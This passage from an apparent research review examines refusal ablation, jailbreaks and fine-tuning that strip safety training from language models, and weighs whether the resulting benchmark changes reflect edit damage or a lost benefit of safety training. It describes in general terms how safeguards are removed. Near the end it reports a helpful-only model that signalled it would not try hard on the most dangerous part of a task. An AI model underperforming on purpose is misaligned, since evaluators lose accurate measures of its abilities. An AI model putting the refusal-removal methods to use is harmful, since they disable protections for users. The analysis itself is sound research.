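Young then tried to remove more of the refusal from the Gemma and OLMo models, using a corrected version of the usual edit, which deletes the refusal direction only partly because of a feature of their architecture. On Gemma-4-31B, the correction cut refusal by another 19.9 points, from 40.4 to 20.5 percent, but average capability fell 21.4 points below the original model's. HumanEval dropped by 53.0 points, MBPP by 33.6, IFEval by 10.4 and MMLU-Pro by 9.7. GSM8K hardly changed, so anyone who tested only grade-school mathematics would have missed the damage. On OLMo-2-32B, the correction cut refusal by another 3.1 points and left average capability 8.1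 points below the original's.

An edit can remove nearly all refusal with little loss of capability. The broader edit left the same Gemma model refusing 0.6 percent of harmful requests and lowered its average capability by only 2.2 points. The loss of capability evidently depends more on how an edit removes refusal than on how much it removes.

Models published by other people are the best evidence that refusal can be removed without much damage. Young tested eight public edited versions of five of the same originals. Four of the eight refused less than Young's best version of the same model, and their average capability stayed within one point of the original's. A public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 14.0 percent for Young's best. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 0.7 and 10.8 percent. The makers may have published these versions because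 they turned out unusually well, but they still show that refusal can be almost completely removed without a large loss on these five tests.

Such results support using carefully made stripped models, at least for skills like those the tests cover. They don't show that the edit left everything else unchanged. Although these public models' benchmark scores barely changed, their answers to harmless requests had drifted further from the originals' answers than the answers of Young's best versions had.

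### Why the usual check for damage fails

People who make stripped models usually look for side effects by comparing the first token of the answers. Given a harmless request, a model assigns a probability to every token that could begin its reply. If P is the original model's set of probabilities and Q is the edited model's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

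where i runs over all the possible tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. It grows as the edited model gives less probability to the openings that the original favoured. The check is quick, because neither model has to write out an answer.

Young selected only edits that kept first-token divergence, averaged over 100 harmless requests, below a fixed limit. The edit that lowered Gemma-4-31B's capability by 21.4 points passed this check. Across 56 modified models, including the repeated runs and the corrected edits, the correlation between first-token divergence and capability change was −0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.29 to +0.24. Among models that had passed the check, lower divergence did not predict which ones had kept their abilities.

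The check covers a single token, which is a very small part of most answers. A model asked to write a program may open with the same word as before and still make a mistake thirty lines later. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, a disturbance too slight to change the opening can grow as the answer continues. Such errors have much more room to build up in a programming problem than in a multiple-choice question. The requests used for the check also differ from the tests. A model can begin its answer to a simple request exactly as it used to and still have lost some of its ability to follow a complicated one.

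Part of the missing correlation could be a statistical artefact. All 56 models had passed the same check, and restricting a measure to a narrow range weakens its correlation with other measures. But divergence varied more in Young's earlier study, and it predicted capability loss no better there. After the same kind of edit, DeepSeek-7B had a divergence of 0.043 and lost 4.5 points on GSM8K, while Mistral-7B had a divergence of 0.317 and lost only 0.2 points.

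A measure that covers the whole answer does better. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* takes the original model's answers to 350 harmless requests and calculates how much less probable the edited model finds them. For each token y in an answer, given everything before it, the difference is

log p_original(y) − log p_edited(y)

and the measure is the average of these differences over all the tokens. Its correlation with capability change was −0.48, so models that had drifted further tended to lose more. It is still a rough guide. The 42 edited models ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 on this measure, and the version of Gemma-4-31B that lost 42 programming problems on MBPP scored only 0.026. Finding out whether an edit has harmed a skill requires a test of that skill.

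### Mathematics and long reasoning

The largest loss in mathematics appears in Young's 2025 study, which compared several publicly available ways of performing refusal ablation. For three models, Young measured benchmark scores before the edit and after three different versions of it. Changes on GSM8K ranged from +1.51 to −18.81 points, with both extremes from Yi-1.5-9B, which scored 70.9 before editing and 72.4, 70.5 or 52.1 afterwards, depending on the edit. The standard error of each score was about 1.3 points, so noise could easily explain the gain but not the large loss. After the edit that caused the large loss, scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by only about 1.5 points each.

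Young suggests that the parts of the model that handle refusal and mathematics may overlap. If so, removing refusal from Yi would necessarily harm its mathematics, yet two of the three edits did no detectable harm. The harmful edit may just have been a bad one, or the two gentler edits may have preserved mathematics by removing less refusal. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it reports refusal rates only for the method that caused the loss. It also counted only answers in a strict format as correct, so part of the drop could come from right answers in the wrong format. Each edit was a single run, and a second one might have turned out differently.

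Losses look more general in reasoning models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four of them, with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. On 487 requests, some clearly harmful and others borderline, deleting a refusal direction cut refusals from 93.4 to 3.5 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and from 60.0 to 7.5 percent for Qwen3-8B. The researchers then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and hard reasoning problems (BBEH Mini). The edited model did worse than the original in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically losing 5 to 30 percent of the original score.

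Some edited models also failed to finish their chain of thought (the reasoning that the model writes out). On a small set of harmful requests, gpt-oss-20b left 2.4 percent of its outputs unfinished before the edit. After the edit, it left 4.1 percent unfinished when the researchers derived the refusal direction from the chain of thought, and 39.9 percent when they derived it from the end of the request. Some chains of thought looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. The benchmark losses come from the version with fewer unfinished outputs, so a failure rate as high as 39.9 percent doesn't explain them.

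Yamaguchi and colleagues take the losses as a sign that refusal and general ability partly overlap in the activations of reasoning models. Long reasoning may also contribute, because the edit acts on every token and a model that writes thousands of them before answering has more chances to go wrong. Young switched reasoning off in the 2026 experiments, so the losses may not stay small when the same models reason.

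Refusal ablation can target refusals that a model learned without safety training of its own, as is probably the case for two of the four reasoning models. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from its much larger R1 model. R1 had safety training, but DeepSeek documents none for the two smaller models, which probably learned to refuse mostly by imitating R1. Unless they had an undocumented safety-training stage, a change in their scores after ablation cannot measure capability lost to such a stage.

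### Deleting a random direction

A capability loss after refusal ablation might come from deleting the refusal direction in particular or from deleting any direction at all. Telling these apart requires a comparison with the same edit applied to a direction unrelated to refusal.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) deleted the refusal direction from six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. As a control, they also deleted randomly chosen directions from the same weights. Every model's MMLU score stayed within 2.1 percent of its original value after either edit.

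On this test, neither the procedure nor the choice of direction did much harm, but MMLU may be a poor way to detect harm. For Gemma-3-12B, the researchers never found a clean refusal direction, and they concluded that their edit had removed much ordinary behaviour along with the refusals. The model's MMLU score still stayed within 2.1 percent of the original. The worst losses in the two studies by Young were in programming and mathematics, where a model has to produce a long answer without a mistake.

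Deleting a random direction is also a weak control, because it removes very little. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction accounts for, on average, 1/d of an activation's squared length, or 0.025 percent when d is 4,000. Deleting a refusal direction may remove far more, because researchers choose it for the large difference in activations along it. A stricter control would delete a direction unrelated to refusal along which the activations are just as large.

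In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, even these mild deletions changed some behaviour. The researchers forced models to begin answers to harmful requests with words the researchers had chosen, then asked the models whether they had meant to say them. Before any edit, Qwen3-14B labelled 83.9 percent of its natural answers and 42.1 percent of the forced ones as intended, a gap of 41.8 points. Deleting the refusal direction reduced the gap to 0.5 points, but deleting random directions also removed it, leaving an average of −3.1 points. The Qwen result is therefore not strong evidence that refusal caused the gap. In Gemma-3-27B, only deleting the refusal direction had this effect.

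The other experiments found large benchmark losses without using a control of this kind. Their edits caused those losses, but it is unclear how much of each loss is related to refusal.

### What a before-and-after comparison identifies

All of these experiments compare a released model before and after an edit, so added training and selection do not contribute to the observed gap. If neither version refuses any test questions, the gap is the part of the tax that the edit recovered minus the damage it did.

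Safety training had a single effect on Yi-1.5-9B's mathematics score, fixed before anyone edited the model. Yet if the gap is read as the tax, the three edits imply that safety training lowered the score by 1.5 points, raised it by 0.4, and raised it by 18.8. Gemma-4-31B gives a similar spread, with average changes from −0.5 to −21.4 points. Differences between edits of the same model can come only from how much each edit recovered, how much it damaged, and chance.

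If the edits recovered some ability, scores should rise more when less refusal remains. One set of results in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* fits this pattern. The four edits of Olmo-3.1-32B left it refusing 68.3, 65.0, 41.7 and 10.8 percent of harmful requests, and its HumanEval score rose by 1.2, 3.0, 4.3 and 4.9 points respectively. HumanEval was also the test on which safety data lowered scores the most in the small trials that Ettinger and colleagues ran for the Instruct variant of Olmo 3.

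But the gains amount to two, five, seven and eight problems out of 164. Four numbers will fall into the expected order by chance one time in 24, and the study covers ten models and five tests, so chance alone should produce one or two such patterns. None of the four edits improved Olmo-3.1-32B on MBPP, the other programming test, and all four edits of OLMo-2-32B lowered its HumanEval score. Repeated runs could show whether the pattern is real, but not whether safety training had removed the model's ability to solve those problems.

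## Changes on tasks that draw no refusals: damage, or a lost benefit of safety training?

A stripped model may score higher on a benchmark only because it answers questions that the released model refused. This cannot explain a change in answers on a task that neither model refuses, so such a change is a side effect of removing the refusals.

Removing refusals does not always have side effects. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that deleting the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The same edit did make refusal less likely, though, when the model answered in its own words. Clearer changes have appeared on two other tasks, predicting share prices and answering questions about common misconceptions.

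### Predicting share prices

Fafuła asked language models to play the research director of an investment fund. For each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, the model read notes from four analysts and the transcript of a debate, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence, chose a time horizon, and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision. The notes and debates already existed, so every model read the same text.

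The study compares the released versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with refusal-ablated versions published by huihui-ai. Each of the four models answered five times for every company in each of 18 weeks, which gives 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all. The released models never refused. Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so Fafuła treats any consistent difference between a released model and its ablated version as a difference in inclination rather than ability.

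The table shows how the stripped models differed from the released ones, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Change after removal | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predictions of a rise, in points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the self-criticism, in words | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
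| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |

Both stripped models were more optimistic, even when the market was falling. In those weeks the difference was 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Their stated confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16 to 30 percent. The stripped Gemma still gave the same prediction all five times in more than 90 percent of cases, as did the other three models.

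The optimism result is the firmest because Fafuła wrote down the prediction before collecting any data. Fafuła also predicted that the stripped models would give fewer answers with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but this prediction failed because hardly any answers from any model were that low. Fafuła chose the 0.60 threshold after seeing the data and finalized the list of uncertainty words after the run. The study covers one task, in Polish, and one publisher's edits, whose exact method is not fully public. It has no control that deletes an unrelated direction, so any edit of this kind might cause the shift.

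A change in a model's inclinations can look like a gain in ability. Poland's index of large companies rose 15.4 percent over the period and gained in 12 of the 18 weeks. In such a market, a model that predicts rises more often will be right more often, even if it judges companies no better. On the large companies, the stripped Gemma's predictions earned an average of 0.57 percent in rising weeks and lost an average of 0.61 percent in falling ones, while the released Gemma's results were close to zero in both. Someone who tested the two models only in rising weeks could conclude that safety training had reduced Gemma's forecasting skill.

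### Two faults in the comparison

Fafuła's pilot study gave a different answer because the released and stripped models it compared differed in more than refusal. Different programs had quantised the two models, storing their weights with less precision to save memory. In the pilot, the stripped model's low-confidence answers had disappeared. When Fafuła repeated the test with the weights exactly as published, the stripped Gemma gave more low-confidence answers than the released one. The pilot's predictions were also much less stable, changing across five repeats in 45 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the main study.

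A separate fault was the outdated chat template that came with the stripped Gemma, which wrapped the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) in stray brackets and line-break codes. Fafuła found this by checking the exact text that reached each model, then discarded all of the stripped Gemma's decisions and collected them again with the official template. The optimism shift for large companies was stronger in the new data, so the template had not caused it.

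Neither fault is related to refusal, but both would affect the gap observed in an ordinary comparison of two downloaded models, where nobody checks the compression or the rendered prompt.

### Lower scores on TruthfulQA

Stripping safety training usually lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions such as whether juice fasts can detoxify the body. In the multiple-choice form, the tester only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model cannot refuse.

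Arditi and colleagues found a loss in all 13 models they edited, from 1.0 point for Llama 2 70B to 5.9 for Yi 6B, although most other scores hardly changed. In each of the five model families, larger models lost less. The four Qwen models, for example, lost 4.6, 3.7, 2.5 and 1.4 points, from smallest to largest.

Arditi and colleagues attribute the lower TruthfulQA scores to the benchmark's categories, which include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies and so come close to subjects that models refuse. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The released Llama 3 8B replied that the government does not lie about this and that no conclusive evidence connects UFOs with aliens. The edited version said there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why a government might hide the truth. Arditi and colleagues also note that in 2023 Yang and colleagues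 saw TruthfulQA scores fall after removing safeguards by fine-tuning, so the loss is not specific to deleting a direction.

Two tests posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026 examined Qwen3.5-27B, a popular model. The first compared the released model with huihui-ai's refusal-ablated version, which had about 216,000 downloads. The ablated version scored 83.78 on MMLU, only 0.66 points below the released model's 84.44. Its TruthfulQA score was 5.75 points lower when measured by whether the model gives the single correct answer the highest probability, and 6.87 points lower when measured by the total probability it gives to all the correct answers.

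Huihui-ai describes its own method as crude, and the tester bet that this crudeness accounted for about 75 percent of the loss. The second test therefore used the more careful procedure of Arditi and colleagues, which compares many possible directions and rejects those that disturb answers to harmless requests. The bet was wrong, because the extra care recovered less than one point on either of the two scoring methods. Huihui-ai's version lost 5.75 and 7.02 points in this round, and the careful edit lost 5.02 and 6.16. The careful edit lost slightly less even though it removed more refusals. Of 39 requests meant to provoke a refusal, the released model refused 35, huihui-ai's version seven, and the careful version none.

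These results come from single edits of one model, and the samples are small. By the first scoring method, the released model answered 329 of the 817 questions correctly, huihui-ai's version 282 and the careful version 288. Both edited versions answered over 40 fewer questions correctly than the released model, which is unlikely to be chance, but the difference of six between them easily could be.

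### Two explanations for one loss

The edit may have damaged the model, in which case the counterfactual model would not show the loss, because it was never edited. Or safety training may have made the released model more truthful, and the edit may have removed that benefit along with the refusals. The counterfactual model would then also score lower than the released one, and the alignment tax on this test would be negative.

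Such a benefit is plausible. The *Tulu 3* team used examples of incomplete, unsupported and indeterminate requests, as well as unsafe ones, to teach its models when not to comply. A model that learns to question a bad request may also learn to question a false premise, like the one about UFOs.

The invented scores below show why the released and stripped models cannot settle the matter between them.

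| | Damage only | Lost benefit only | Some of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counterfactual model | 56 | 50 | 53 |
| Released model | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Stripped model | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Observed gap** | **−6** | **−6** | **−6** |
| **Alignment tax** | **0** | **−6** | **−3** |

An outsider can measure only the released and stripped models, and each has the same score in every column. A checkpoint from just before safety training would supply the missing score if the developer did all the other training first. If it scored 56, safety training had no effect on truthfulness and the edit did all the harm. If it scored 50, safety training had raised truthfulness by six points. No such checkpoint exists if the developer mixed the safety data with the rest of the training data.

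Even a score of 50 would not prove that the edit had reversed the training. The edit might have left the benefit in place and damaged something else by the same amount. Comparing individual answers would help, because a reversal should bring back the mistakes the model made before the training.

### Is the loss intrinsic?

The person who ran the two LessWrong tests concluded that about 88 percent of the loss in Qwen3.5-27B came from refusal ablation itself and the rest from huihui-ai's crude method. The small difference between the two edits partly supports this, since it suggests that choosing the direction more carefully would not have saved much of the score.

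But an intrinsic loss can still be either damage or a lost benefit. In all three columns of the invented example, the six points could be an unavoidable result of deleting the refusal direction. The author's suggestion that refusal and truthfulness are entangled inside the model also fits both explanations. Safety training may have created the entanglement by teaching the model to be wary of false claims and harmful requests together, in which case a model without that training would lack the wariness too. If the entanglement existed before safety training, the edit removed something that the counterfactual model would still have.

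Some evidence suggests the refusal direction exists before safety training. Arditi and colleagues gave harmful and harmless instructions to four base models. The base models' activations on harmful instructions lined up with the refusal direction of the corresponding chat model, much as the chat model's own activations did. The researchers infer that safety training repurposes a representation the base model already has.

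*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that deleting the chat model's own refusal direction cut Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to zero, while deleting a direction derived from the base model cut them only to 87 percent. But in a small Qwen model, deleting the base direction cut refusals to 13 percent, compared with 4 percent for the chat direction. Post-training seems to build on something in the base model and change it, by an amount that varies between models. Deleting the changed version could therefore both do damage and remove a benefit of safety training.

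Refusal ablation may not cause this loss in every model. A July 2026 follow-up, *what abliteration actually costs and why kl won't tell you*, applied the careful method to four models. It uses a version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer to each question, because people can guess many of the original answers from the options alone. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 49.9 to 46.3 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell less. Yi-1.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B showed no significant loss.

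If the lost-benefit explanation is right, models with more safety training should lose more. The follow-up post couldn't test this even roughly, because its author had not saved the models' original refusal rates. The result for Gemma is also uncertain, since the post cites another group that measured a loss of 8.3 points with the original scoring. There is reason for some caution about the post's results, because each model had only one edit and LessWrong's automated moderation rejected the post under a rule against AI-assisted writing.

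The same post reports a larger effect when models wrote their own answers. The stripped Qwen made at least one false claim on 30.6 percent of 790 questions, against 18.6 percent for the released version. Llama's rate rose from 42.2 to 47.7 percent, while Gemma's hardly changed. Many of the new errors were invented details. For example, the released Qwen said that the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, while the stripped one confidently named a composer. Language models graded the answers and agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa 0.61), so the difference between versions is more reliable than the exact rates.

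To test whether Qwen had lost knowledge, the author trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. The classifier was right 87.3 percent of the time before the edit and 86.7 percent after. The edit evidently changed how readily the model stated popular falsehoods but left the information in place, so one kind of damage, the loss of knowledge, is unlikely. This does not show where the released model's greater truthfulness came from, because a model without safety training could have the same knowledge and be as ready as the edited model to repeat a misconception.

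### Training with and without safety data

The Tülu 3 trial that left out the safety data measures the benefit of safety training directly, though on a small scale. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.8 on TruthfulQA with the safety data and 45.5 without it, a benefit of 1.3 points. Its MMLU score barely changed, at 62.1 with the data and 62.0 without it. This is the pattern to expect if safety training raises truthfulness and doesn't affect general knowledge.

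The effect is too small to be strong evidence. When the team left out other datasets unrelated to safety, the TruthfulQA score changed by between −1.6 and +2.1 points. However, TruthfulQA scores fell as the team trained on more of their full mixture, so the smaller training set may have raised the score slightly and hidden part of the benefit. Safety data can also lower the score. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), adding 20,000 safety examples raised the TruthfulQA score from 50.8 to 52.3, but adding 200,000 lowered it to 48.2.

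Losing a benefit of one or two points could explain the whole drop in some of the models that Arditi and colleagues edited, such as Llama 2 70B and Qwen 72B, but not the five to seven points that Qwen3.5-27B lost. Either Qwen3.5-27B's safety training improved truthfulness far more than the Tülu 3 data did, or the edits caused some damage. Damage seems somewhat more likely, but Qwen3.5-27B is a much newer model, and none of the LessWrong tests included a version of it from before safety training.

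### Caution or collateral damage

Fafuła's results leave the same question open about optimism. Safety training may have made both models less likely to give favourable predictions, and removing it may have partly reversed that. Fafuła rejects this kind of explanation and describes the changes as collateral damage. The released models never refused the task, so there was no hidden opinion for the edit to reveal. And if the edit had merely made the models less inhibited, both should have become more confident, but Gemma became less confident.

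These arguments count against the idea that stripped models simply speak more freely, but they don't rule out a lost effect of safety training. Safety training can make a model more cautious even about questions it is willing to answer. Google and Alibaba trained their models separately, so one company's safety training could have raised its model's stated confidence while the other's lowered it. Undoing both would then produce opposite changes.

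Fafuła also argues against the explanation that the stripped models simply became worse at the task. Every answer was in the required format, and on the other checks of how well the models followed instructions, the stripped Qwen matched the released one. The stripped Gemma did slightly worse, naming a specific price or level that would change its mind in 85 percent of cases, down from 95 percent. These results are good evidence against a general breakdown, but an edit can give a model a new inclination while leaving it fully able to follow instructions.

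Fafuła did not test either model as it was before safety training. If that earlier version predicted rises about as often as the stripped model, the edit would probably have restored an earlier tendency. If it predicted them about as often as the released model, the optimism would be new.

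## Experiments in which the original model is known

Comparing a released model with a stripped one leaves out the most important score, that of the model that would have existed without safety training. Researchers can measure such a score in an experiment where they add the refusals themselves. They test a model, train it to refuse some subject, remove the refusals, and test it again. The first test shows how well the model would have performed without the added refusals.

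In the notation of the gap equation, the starting model scores R + T and the model after removal scores R + (T − N) − D + E. The difference is

original score − score after removal = N + D − E

where N is the tax that removal did not undo, D is the damage from removal, and E is the effect of any added training. Outsiders cannot measure this difference for a company's own safety training, because they never see the original score.

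### Teaching models to refuse mathematics and biology

Nikolić and colleagues used this design in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They chose harmless subjects because a program can mark answers in mathematics or multiple-choice biology, while only an expert can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. Their five test sets drew on GSM8K, MATH and the biology questions in WMDP. Before they added any refusals, Llama 3.1 70B scored 93.9 percent on GSM8K and 79.2 percent on the biology questions. On MATH, it scored 90.1 percent at the easiest level and 44.5 percent at the hardest.

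The researchers used two methods to make the Llama models refuse questions. The first was a system prompt instructing the model not to answer questions on a given subject. With this prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model refused 99.6 percent of GSM8K problems, but the 8-billion-parameter model refused only 69.5 percent. The second was fine-tuning on about 9,000 mathematics questions or 10,000 biology questions, each paired with a refusal. After this training, both models refused about 95 percent of GSM8K problems.

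For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the refusals Anthropic had already trained into the model. They had a language model rewrite GSM8K problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking without changing the arithmetic, and Claude refused 92.8 percent of the rewritten problems. Because the odd wording might itself have made the problems harder, they also produced versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if Claude solved its harmless version.

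Nikolić and colleagues had the original models, so they could also measure one kind of alignment tax without removing the refusal training. They tested whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama that refused one subject had become worse at another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Subject refused | Test | Original model | Refusals from fine-tuning | Refusals from an instruction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
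| Mathematics | MMLU, humanities and social science | 83.6 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Biology | MATH, easiest level | 88.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 |

The researchers found no significant difference on either test. The MMLU test had 1,425 questions, so the standard error of each score is about one point, and the researchers could have missed a drop of about that size. This direct method works only for subjects the model still answers. If a model refuses mathematics, researchers have to get it to answer before they can measure whether it has become worse at the subject.

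### Getting the answers back

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight ways of getting past a model's refusals. Most were jailbreaks, which do not change the model's weights. One method fine-tuned the model further on ordinary questions and correct answers in the refused subject, which produces a stripped model in the usual sense. This training largely restored the original accuracy in both mathematics and biology. When the refusals came from an instruction, the simplest way of cancelling the instruction restored accuracy completely.

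Some jailbreaks did far worse. The researchers define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is missing from the model's answers after a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The largest loss of accuracy in mathematics was 92 percent. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the standing instruction, one jailbreak removed 91 percent of its accuracy on GSM8K. The model had originally solved 93.9 percent of the problems, so about 8 percent of its answers would be correct under the jailbreak.

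The wrong answers could look cooperative. One problem asked how much more cargo a worker with several pay rises would earn than a colleague after 20 shipments. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms when the wording was harmless, and refused when the cargo was drugs. After a jailbreak, it answered the drug version and explained its working in detail, but applied the pay rises wrongly and got 7 kilograms.

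How often a method ended refusals did not predict how accurate the answers were. On the biology questions, fine-tuning and one of the jailbreaks ended refusals about equally often in the 70-billion-parameter model with the standing instruction, but the jailbreak reduced accuracy much more. In the largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters, the jailbreaks that ended refusals most often on biology questions tended to reduce accuracy the most. Larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, and accuracy did not consistently fall more on harder problems. For example, the jailbreak that removed 91 percent of the accuracy on GSM8K removed somewhat over 80 percent at the hardest level of MATH.

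These results are relevant to stripped models because they distinguish lost ability from damage, which is impossible by comparison with the released model alone. Every jailbreak acted on the same weights. If one method recovers nearly all of the original accuracy from those weights, the ability must still be there, and another method's errors come from that method. Earlier work cited by Nikolić and colleagues also supports this conclusion. Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that jailbreak techniques lowered scores on MMLU questions. Andriushchenko and colleagues found little loss on tasks in which a model acts as an agent, but they tried only one jailbreak.

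None of the eight methods was refusal ablation, the edit used to make many of today's stripped models. The experiment shows that removing refusals can do great harm or almost none, but it did not measure how much harm ablation does. A researcher could measure this with the same design by training a model to refuse mathematics, deleting the refusal direction, and comparing the result with the original model on mathematics problems.

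### How far the result limits the alignment tax

The conclusion that the alignment tax is at most small is sound for the refusals that Nikolić and colleagues added. How well it applies to commercial safety training depends on how closely those refusals resemble that training.

The standing instruction is unlike safety training because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model's underlying ability cannot have changed. Recovering full accuracy in this case shows that the model can disregard an instruction without harm to its performance, but it doesn't show whether training reduces ability.

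Fine-tuning on refusals is closer to real safety training, but these experiments used less of it and taught a simpler task. The models saw at most about 10,000 examples, all on one subject, and only had to learn to decline whenever that subject came up. Olmo 3 Instruct had about 110,000 safety prompts in supervised fine-tuning alone, and commercial models have to distinguish dangerous requests from innocent ones that use the same words. The amount of training could matter, as it did in the artificial-grammar experiments on forgetting.

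The researchers' method of reversing this training also makes a loss harder to detect. The fine-tuning data contained correct answers in the subject of the test, so the model may have learned mathematics while unlearning refusal. Any such gain is a positive E in the equation and can hide N and D. Suppose that refusal training and its removal together lowered a model's mathematics score by three points, and that the new examples raised it by three. The final score would equal the original despite the loss. A simple control would be to fine-tune the original model on the same questions and answers. If its score also rose by three points, the fair comparison would be with that higher score.

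A smaller problem is that the study measures accuracy only on the questions a model answered. One jailbreak that appeared to preserve accuracy on biology got answers to fewer than 200 of the 1,000 questions. If those questions were easier than average, the true loss of accuracy is larger than the measured loss.

The starting models limit these experiments more firmly, because they were chat models that had already been through Meta's post-training, including its safety training. Nikolić and colleagues call them "unaligned", meaning that they had not yet learned to refuse mathematics or biology. If Meta's safety training had lowered the GSM8K score from 96 to 93.9, the experiment would have started from 93.9, and a return to that score would have counted as complete recovery.

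The Claude test has the same limit, even though it uses a company's real safety training. The researchers compared Claude's answers to harmful-sounding problems with its answers to versions about unicorns, and found that accuracy fell by up to 26 percent after a jailbreak. Both sets of answers came from the same safety-trained model, so if safety training had made Claude worse at all mathematics, both scores would be lower and the comparison would not show it.

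The experiment is still good evidence against the idea that refusal must reduce capability. It shows that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject about 95 percent of the time and afterwards return to roughly its original accuracy in that subject.

### The retrained model as a standard

Researchers in machine unlearning face the same problem when they try to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model, often to protect the privacy of the people in the data. According to *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), they commonly train another model from scratch without that data and treat it as the gold standard. They then compare the two models' outputs, or how quickly each model learns the deleted data.

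*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, separates exact methods from approximate ones. Exact methods retrain the model on the remaining data, but faster than training from scratch. They guarantee that the result has the same statistical distribution as a model trained from scratch without the deleted data. Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees.

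The guarantee concerns a distribution because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Likewise, the counterfactual model could have been any of a range of models, as the repeated Tülu 3 runs illustrate. A stripped model should fall within that range, but it doesn't have to match any one of those models exactly.

By this standard, stripping safety training is at best approximate unlearning, with the safety examples as the data to forget. Refusal ablation attempts even less, because it aims to delete only one behaviour that the safety examples taught, rather than their whole influence on the model.

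Results in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) show why unlearning researchers want the retrained model for comparison. In one test, classifiers had to forget 100 randomly chosen classes. A classifier retrained without them recognised none of the forgotten classes and scored 76.0 percent on the remaining ones. One approximate method cut accuracy on the forgotten classes to 1.5 percent, but it also cut accuracy on the remaining classes to 11.4 percent. Testing only the forgetting would have missed this damage, just as testing only whether a stripped model still refuses can miss damage to its other skills.

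Another method in the same table scored 80.5 percent on the remaining classes, 4.5 points higher than the retrained classifier. Those 4.5 points count as an error because the aim is to match the retrained classifier, which never saw the removed data. People who use stripped models to estimate the alignment tax usually treat a higher score as a sign that the edit has recovered more of what the model lost in safety training, but the edit may have raised the score above what the model would have achieved without that training.

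The unlearning standard is hard to apply because someone has to retrain the model. The *Machine Unlearning* survey describes retraining as often impractical because of the time and computing power required, and says the same difficulty affects the many measures that depend on a retrained model. A large language model would take far more time and computing power to retrain than the classifiers in most unlearning experiments. Redoing only the post-training would take much less than starting from scratch, but would still require the company's data and the model as it was before post-training.

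Some tests do not require retraining. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* proposes checking whether a model's behaviour still depends statistically on the deleted data. Applied to a stripped model, such a test could reveal that its behaviour still depends on the safety examples. But outsiders rarely have those examples, and the test would not measure how much the safety training had changed the model's benchmark scores. A model might show clear signs of its safety training and still be exactly as good at mathematics as it would have been without it.

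### Developers' helpful-only models

AI companies are better placed than anyone else to make the model that would have existed without safety training, and some make something close to it for internal use. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers train without safety constraints to never refuse requests. Leading companies use them widely to look for dangerous abilities and to check whether a safety-trained model has begun to behave like one without safeguards.

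A helpful-only model can come closer to the model that would have existed without safety training. The developer can train it from the same pretrained weights, repeating the ordinary post-training with the same private data and template but leaving out the safety examples. This avoids both the performance loss from safety training and the damage from editing it out. Anyone who starts from the released model has to try to undo the changes that safety training made to the weights.

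Some helpful-only models are made differently. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model restricted to vetted partners, Anthropic describes helpful-only variants as having their harmlessness safeguards "trained away". This wording suggests that the variants first acquired safeguards and then lost them through more training. If so, they are also stripped models, although Anthropic had the full training data and far more computing power than the people who publish uncensored models.

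The helpful-only model's behaviour fits that reading. Anthropic used it for tests on hazardous biology, where refusals would have lowered the scores. Another Claude model then searched 1,700 transcripts of those tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher read the ones it flagged. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but did the task. In two more, it indicated that it would not try very hard at the most dangerous part. Anthropic concluded that this probably did not affect the results much, since the model generally did the work anyway. Anthropic also reported that the helpful-only variant of the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, occasionally refused or underperformed.

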